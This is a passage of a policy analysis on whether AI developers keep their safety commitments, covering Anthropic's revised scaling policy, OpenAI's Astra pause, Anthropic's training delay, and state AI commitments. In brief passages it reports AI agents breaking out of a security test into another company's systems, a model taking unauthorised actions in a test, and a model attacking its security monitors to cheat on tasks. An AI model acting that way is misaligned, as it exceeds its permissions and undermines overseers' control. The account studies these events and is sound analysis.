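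Anthropic gave three more reasons in its announcement. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because stronger models had appeared before such studies could finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would alarm other companies and governments into acting, but it did not think such unclear evidence would do so.

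Anthropic also gave a political reason: governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. It added that some safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. It quoted the research organisation RAND, which considered security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, but thought this would go against the policy's spirit.

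These reasons support different changes. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write better thresholds, or to act cautiously in doubtful cases, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it switched on its ASL-3 protections without being sure that its model needed them. Only the collective-action argument, together with the claim that some safeguards are out of reach, supports giving up the promise to pause.

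Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a more uncomfortable reason. He had helped invent this kind of policy with the evaluation group METR in 2023, before joining Anthropic, and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities that would trigger the next level of safeguards. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well develop those abilities within two years, and he saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without something like a pause, possibly one lasting years. He did not think his colleagues had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself and wanted to remove it.

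If he is right, a promise with severe consequences for a company can bias the measurement that is supposed to trigger them. Removing the consequences makes it easier for the company to report the result honestly, but only because the result matters less when the company will carry on regardless.

The accounts also differ on what mattered most. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, but Karnofsky wrote that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The announcement presents politics as a major reason, whereas Karnofsky thought the poor prospects for regulation were already known and the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. In a note to the essay, he acknowledged that people explain the change differently and said he considered both his own account and the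 company's honest.

That is plausible, since large organisations often do things for several reasons, but the dates are harder to explain. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2, which still opened with the old commitment. One adviser's opinion is not company policy, but readers that spring could not have known that the person working most closely on the commitment wanted to drop it.

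Anthropic's explanation is partly applicatory, disputing how the norm applies, and partly justificatory, disputing the norm itself. Anthropic still holds that the world needs the strong safeguards, and it would accept them if everyone else did. This part of its case is applicatory because it treats the norm as right but not binding on one company alone. Yet if every developer accepted that argument, each would wait for the others and none would have to pause first. The old policy was distinctive because it offered a company willing to go first. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't think unilateral commitments "were ever a good idea", so the explanation is justificatory on this point.

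### What Anthropic added and kept

Anthropic kept its protections, including the ASL-3 safeguards, and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. It kept a senior official responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and an annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to adopt.

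The main additions were Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes what Anthropic's models can do, how Anthropic thinks they could cause a catastrophe, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining danger. It covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which matters because a model can do harm before its public release. The Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets it will grade itself on, not "hard commitments".

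If Anthropic decides that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must explain in its Risk Report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve that report. Anthropic promised in its old policy to stop in certain circumstances, but now it mostly promises to explain why it has not stopped. A long justification from Anthropic is therefore partly an act of compliance, like the explanations that the Seoul signatories promised.

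The explanation may still be hard to write. Karnofsky's best evidence is what happened after Anthropic published a report when it activated ASL-3. When someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He described this as a pressure against changes that increase risk, though not a veto.

Karnofsky also credited the old policy with improving Anthropic's protection against misuse. Its promise of strong protection led researchers to prioritise classifiers, which are separate systems that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. Making them work required help from many teams with other priorities, and he believed Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy. He has a stake in the matter, and he was unsure whether the result justified the effort.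 But he saw the work happen and directly claims that the policy constrained behaviour, in this case over a safeguard Anthropic was able to build. The threat of a pause apparently had little to do with it. He thought most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the leadership had publicly declared a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it.

It is not yet clear whether the Roadmap can work in the same way. One early result is favourable, though Anthropic both set the test and judged the result. In February it set itself the goal of finding more serious ways round its chemical and biological weapons safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to find flaws. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an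 automated attacker with bounties run between April and September.

### Had Anthropic made a promise?

Much of the anger was about what people at Anthropic had said the old scaling policy meant. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He had been asking about another assurance he thought Anthropic had given, that it would not advance the state of AI. By his account, staff told him that assurance had been vague, but the scaling policy was a real commitment and he should hold the company to it.

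Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the sentence in bold about pausing, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

Hubinger defended himself in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that he had been answering a claim about what the policy contained, that its conditions were in the text, and that he had not claimed the text would never change. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation, and that this now looked extremely unlikely. Habryka compared the situation to a website owner who assures a worried user that the privacy policy forbids sharing private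 messages, then a week later changes the policy, as one of its clauses allows, and shares the messages. The owner's description was accurate when he gave it, but the user had asked what would happen to the messages.

Habryka's argument is stronger here, because the critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause. The wider charge, that Anthropic used the impression to recruit staff and quiet critics, rests largely on private conversations. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and could not recall hearing such promises himself. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

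Karnofsky argued that the policy had always allowed revision and that people should judge changes on their merits. He said that a rigid promise made in ignorance can force a company to do something that no longer helps anyone, and that people who fear being called dishonourable will be slow to admit mistakes. He also rejected the idea that a policy open to revision is worthless, noting that this revision had taken a year of effort. That effort is evidence that the old policy constrained the company, but it shows only that the policy slowed its own revision. Karnofsky doubted that any leading AI company would halt or greatly slow its work because of such a policy.

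Few critics thought Anthropic should keep the promise simply because it was a promise. Habryka thought the old policy was obviously unworkable. He had argued for years that no AI company could protect its weights from state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and remembered staff telling him that he did not understand security. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon the commitment, but that people should still hold it responsible for breaking its word. Mowshowitz similarly thanked Anthropic for admitting the change before it was in violation, but argued that it had still made future promises by Anthropic and other companies harder to believe.

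Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the revision as an attempt to find the firm commitments that would do the most good in a political climate worse than the company had expected. Habryka replied that a company cannot experiment with firm commitments, because a commitment made as an experiment is not firm.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, two GovAI researchers who analysed the new policy and were speaking only for themselves, were rather negative about it at first but changed their minds while studying it. Initially, they mainly thought that Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. A pause would have been a credible alarm, and releasing a model in breach of the promise would have caused a scandal. A Risk Report that admits the danger and justifies the release would neither raise that alarm nor cause a scandal.

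They became more positive for two reasons. They came to value the new documents, especially the coverage of internal models, and they thought dropping the promise and explaining why was better than the two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have fallen behind and lost its influence on safety. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but that would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it was not.

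Their comparison assumes that Anthropic would not have paused under any version of the policy, and they wrote that they had already thought a pause unlikely. On that assumption, Anthropic gave up very little, but someone who had put the chance of a real pause at one in three would reasonably see a much larger loss. They also listed easy promises that Anthropic had not made, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, and complained that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework". An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted significant parts of it.

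### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. The first revision, in early April, made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause and added that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification.

Later that month Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, which is a real new check on the company. The July revision, version 3.4, was more mixed. Anthropic must now say so if it redacts a public report. But it had previously promised to share the complete report with all regular staff, and now it has to share it with at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and that some of the information was very sensitive.

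The same revision narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. AI tools might do so much of the research that progress would be far slower without them, yet only offset a decline in other sources of improvement, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might simply continue. The reasoning is defensible, and Anthropic admitted that the threshold had been difficult to define. But the promises to delay and the automatic outside review both depend on this definition, so narrowing it postpones them.

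Anthropic listed these changes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that August, and version 3.4 was still the newest on its policy page at the start of December. Between those dates, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to work on security, although its old promise to pause was no longer in force (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

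### How often companies explain themselves at all

Cases like these give a misleading picture of how developers usually behave, because these cases became known through public arguments. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments shows how many shortfalls never lead to a public argument. They scored all 16 signatories on 30 indicators, using what each company had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

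The researchers could count only what companies disclosed, so a firm that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, the same as a firm with no protection. Their figures also predate all four of the cases above. But they suggest that the public often couldn't tell whether a company had kept a promise, and a company doesn't have to justify a breach that outsiders can't detect. Journalists noticed the missing Gemini report because Google had published such reports before and had publicly released the new model. A company that had never published one might have faced no questions.

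The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, for which a panel of outside experts reviews public information and companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and none of the eight companies scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The institute is also a campaign group. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. Its low marks for catastrophe planning partly reflect a view that no company has an adequate plan, which most of the companies would dispute. When Reuters asked the companies about the grades, Google DeepMind said it would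 keep improving its safety work as its models advanced, and xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic response.

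## Have AI developers accepted real costs to keep within safety limits?

A company can excuse a missing safety report in a few minutes, but when it stops work on a valuable model to stay within a safety norm, it gives up something of value, such as time, revenue or a release. During 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their most advanced models and gave safety as the reason. These decisions are better evidence that safety norms constrain the companies than any explanation is, provided that the companies really lost something and would not have done the same for other reasons.

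### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn rewards) on its latest models intended for release.

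On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

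Most of the other dates come from two later OpenAI statements, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026).

| Work | What OpenAI did | When the work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused it for two weeks after the July incident | Smaller-scale work came back first, under stricter controls |
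| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back for longer | 28 August |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules | Paused it from 7 August | Piece by piece, with a significant number of jobs still waiting on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Held them back | Still waiting on 1 September |

Other work on Astra continued throughout, because some of its training and testing already met the new rules. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the more secure environments first. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.)

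OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave a figure only for the computing power used in monitoring. Automated systems now monitor the models and alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is less than 20 per cent of the company's total. If the monitored work were half of that total, monitoring would add about a tenth, which is still a lot for a company competing to train models quickly.

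### Did the framework cause the pause?

Under the framework, a model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 called for halting further development, not just slowing it, until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But specifying a standard is much easier than building everything it requires, and work that meets the standard can then continue. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it announced stricter controls, stopped the work that fell short of them and continued the rest.

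The framework does not explain the two-week pause in reinforcement learning well. *Path to Astra* links the pause to the July incident, and the pause covered OpenAI's latest models generally. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, and the framework's rule about safeguards during development applied only at Critical, the next level up. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring before July had left out some of the training runs and other work in which models used tools. The pause gave it time to extend monitoring to that work, which the framework had not made it do.

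The measures aimed at Astra itself are better evidence for the framework. Astra had played no part in the July break-in, and OpenAI acted within a day of deciding that the model might be Critical. It had already required monitoring when models of Sol's ability or higher used tools in reinforcement learning and evaluations. After 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The framework defined a category for the danger and listed how to respond. Still, a company whose agents had just broken into someone else's computers would probably have taken extra care with a model that was much better at hacking, whatever its policy required.

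Anthropic is a rough comparison, because it had similar trouble that summer but a different policy. In late July it reported two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, while OpenAI still had a written rule about developing Critical models. Since both companies stopped training after an incident, the incidents probably mattered more than the written rules.

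But the two decisions were not independent. The incidents had prompted an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, and some people in the industry credited it with the pauses. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so another break-in could have been very expensive for them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. If companies hold back mainly because an incident has frightened them, they will usually do so too late to prevent that incident.

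### How OpenAI justified releasing Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In the same statement, it concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards meet that condition, so OpenAI could give Astra its highest danger rating and clear it for sale on the same day. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

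OpenAI supported its conclusion with test results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to widen access later to people defending computer systems.

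These are large improvements, but they don't show how much risk remained. If a model refuses 91.5 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts will get through at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI has other systems that screen requests and look for abuse, so the real figure could be far lower. The cheating test closely resembled the July incident, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI gave no number for how small a risk has to be before its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, and OpenAI itself decided that the condition was met, although it wanted to sell Astra.

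OpenAI said early in the delay that it was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (10 August 2026). The framework may have affected how long OpenAI took and what protections it added, but there is little sign that the company seriously considered not releasing Astra. On 18 August, during the framework's first Critical case, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. It wanted the policy to cover training as well as release, which would probably make it stricter in some respects.

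OpenAI warned that Astra's new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and that it expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted. A company that annoys paying customers gives up some of their goodwill, although they might have been much angrier about a model that attacked their systems.

Later in September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, CBS News reported. This went further in one respect, because OpenAI withheld a release instead of adding safeguards to it. How much this cost OpenAI depends on what replaced the model. If a company releases an improved version a few weeks later, it loses only those weeks of sales, rather than everything it would have earned from a model it abandoned.

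### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation to slow AI development and described steps the company was taking voluntarily. Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

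Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported his argument that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a full six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

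Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff from teams that train and run its models to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Staff who know how to train frontier models are scarce, so moving them may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay. The transfers also make it harder for Anthropic to spend the six weeks improving the model in other ways. However, outsiders cannot easily check the transfers, and Anthropic could reverse them without announcing it.

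The other new step concerned recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research to make future models more capable. It called this an experiment. Amodei wanted the law to impose a longer wait on everyone, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

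The 14-day promise leaves Anthropic considerable leeway, because the company decides which models advance the frontier and its staff can use a new model immediately for other purposes, such as alignment research. The promise changes nothing if Anthropic already spent about two weeks testing a new model before its researchers could use it, but if they normally started on the first day, they now lose two weeks of help from the best available model each time.

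### Why critics thought the measures were too small

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought it was slightly too low.

Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run can set it back by only a few days, because its research did not stop. Its researchers can keep improving their training methods, and the computers it would have used for pretraining can run other experiments. When training starts in January, it will use what the researchers have learned by then. The next model may arrive several weeks late but somewhat better than it would have been, and later models may hardly be late at all.

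Lifland was more positive about the waiting period. He estimated that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a 60-to-90-day wait, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. He still wanted a much longer slowdown and preferred to pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international agreement.

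The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that humans would lose control after six more generations of Anthropic's Claude, and that no progress would happen during each wait. Even then, he calculated, six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He also objected that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors did too.

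Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally. Amodei rejects this as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. They disagree about what would make people safe, which is a separate question from whether a norm changed what Anthropic did. A norm can make a company delay longer than it otherwise would, even if the delay is far too short to prevent a disaster.

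Anthropic probably gave up much less of its technical lead than "six weeks" suggests. METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress over the following year, including the pause, as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic did not stop completely. It may, however, lose sales if customers switch to a rival's newer model while they wait.

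### What the share price can tell us

Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, in the largest initial offering on record. On the day of Amodei's essay, the shares rose 15.9 per cent to close at $106.45, so shareholders did not seem to object to any sacrifice the delay involved.

The rise is hard to interpret, however, because the shares had also climbed steeply on the previous trading day, before Amodei published his essay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite rose on both days too, but by much less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) puts its gain on the day of the essay at 1.45 per cent. Over the weekend between the two trading days, rumours spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm the rumours and some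 experts thought they were overblown, but investors may have bought shares because of them.

Investors could also have disliked the delay and still pushed the price up. For example, the delay itself might have lowered their valuation of the company by 2 per cent, while a lower risk of a damaging incident raised it by 3 per cent and unrelated excitement raised it by 15 per cent. The shares would then rise about 16 per cent. Investors may instead have taken the delay as a sign of strength, since a company that feared losing its customers would be less likely to slow down. Anthropic may then have lost little by delaying because it was doing well, and a struggling competitor would find it harder to do the same.

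A share price reflects how investors reacted after the announcement. Anthropic's leaders had to decide before they knew that reaction, and they may have expected the delay to cost more than it did. But if restraint turns out to raise a company's value, later delays will be weaker evidence that a safety norm is making anyone give something up.

### Slowing down without a promise

Anthropic announced the delay nine months after it removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The revised policy does not appear to have required the delay, since neither of its two remaining promises to delay applies to the close race Amodei described.

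Anthropic's delay in November shows that it will accept a short interruption without a promise, but provides little evidence about whether it would accept a long one. A sceptic about written commitments could argue that Anthropic acted when it thought it should and never needed its old promise, but that promise was meant for a much harder case. Karnofsky had feared that dangerous test results would force the company to pause for years, whereas in November Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long.

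Amodei's proposed legislation would restore something like the old rule and apply it to all AI developers. It would let the government block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This fits Anthropic's argument in February that such limits should bind the whole industry. Anthropic's voluntary steps make the proposal more credible and may also help the company shape the eventual law. No law seems to have forced the delay, but expected regulation may well have encouraged it.

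Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei denied that a security incident, or a credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The summer's incidents probably still had some influence, since they had exposed weaknesses in security and alignment, the two areas Anthropic now wanted time to improve.

Anthropic's reputation among people who care about AI safety had also suffered. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. In mid-November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. These critics matter commercially because Anthropic recruits partly on its reputation for caution.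 Amodei wrote that many employees had joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which one.

Anthropic's concern for its reputation is probably the best explanation for the 14-day wait and for announcing everything so publicly. A norm still constrained Anthropic if it slowed down because its staff and critics expected it to, since their shared expectation changed its conduct. The work on protecting model weights is weaker evidence, because the weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets and it would want to protect them from theft even if nobody expected it to be careful.

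Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he had defended the company's record with a list of decisions that included holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away companies controlled from China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the removal of the pause commitment, was only partly persuaded. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes compel its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

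According to Johnson, Amodei has said he could extend the training delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. A long extension would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks that safety norms constrain Anthropic, especially if a rival released a better model in the meantime and Anthropic's new shareholders began to complain.

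## How do states explain departures from their own AI commitments?

Amodei's proposed legislation would make governments responsible for holding AI companies to safety limits. Governments have departed from some of their own AI commitments, and they can do so in ways that companies cannot. A legislature can postpone a law before anyone breaks it, and an army can classify the evidence of what it did.

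### Promises to regulate

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on companies that sell or use "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help the police. These companies must manage the system's risks, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2025, after the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied, "There is no stop the clock." That November the Commission proposed a delay. Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028, a year later than first planned.

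The Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have technical standards for complying with the law. European standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline for writing them, and several countries had not appointed enforcement authorities. The Commission also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and make Europe more competitive.

This excuse is better than most because anyone could check that the standards were late. But it justifies a delay only until the standards exist. The Commission first proposed that the duties apply once the standards were complete, or in 2027 and 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but keep the delay in place even if the standards arrive early. The standards were already late when Regnier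 ruled out a delay in July, so pressure from industry may have mattered more than the Commission admitted. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had said in June that she might support postponing parts of the law if the standards were not ready.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After the party won, its promise became much vaguer. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate the following year, but no bill had appeared by the end of 2025.

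Ministers told Parliament that they were still refining their proposals and would consult the public in due course. They could say this without admitting a breach, since a government can refine a proposal indefinitely. They came closer to abandoning their manifesto promise when they argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point where people use it. A medical or financial regulator can supervise how a hospital or bank uses AI, but the promise was of rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. British newspapers reported another reason, that ministers did not want to get ahead of the Trump administration.

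### Israel's account of human review

In November 2023 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) described an AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", which recommended targets in Gaza to intelligence analysts. The IDF said the goal was for the system's recommendation to completely match a person's own identification of the target. Israel set this standard itself. It had attended an international conference on military AI in The Hague that February but did not sign the resulting call to action.

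On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into another system, Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army had approved its suggestions almost automatically. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said the main check was whether the target was male, even though the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

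In a reply that the *Guardian* published in full, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the definitions in international law and the IDF's own rules.

Most of the IDF's reply could be true even if the officers' account is too. An army can require an independent examination, and its analysts can still complete it in 20 seconds. At that speed, one analyst could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, it would take about nine years. The IDF did not say how long a review usually took. Its statement shows that it recognised a norm of human review, but not what its analysts did.

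### What the United States had promised

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before deployment, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review because of urgent military need. The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves or require a person to approve each attack. American diplomats told a UN meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that the right level of judgment depended on the weapon and the situation.

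In February 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It is not legally binding, but endorsing states agree that their armed forces should use AI in line with international law, test it rigorously, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither document gives the company that supplies the AI any say over how the military uses it.

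### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked the company to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

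Amodei defended the limits mainly on technical grounds. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic added that removing the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

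The Department's main argument was about authority. In a January 2026 memorandum, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts include the words "any lawful use". One section was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". On 24 February he told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence.

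Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, later argued on constitutional grounds that control of the military belonged to the commander-in-chief, not to a technology company.

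This was mainly a disagreement about who sets the limits, rather than a departure from an American commitment. The United States had promised appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and no public evidence shows that it planned to use Claude in a way that would break this promise. Sean Parnell, the Department's chief spokesman, wrote during the dispute that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. According to Fox News, the military also said that humans made the final decisions when it used AI in the war with Iran.

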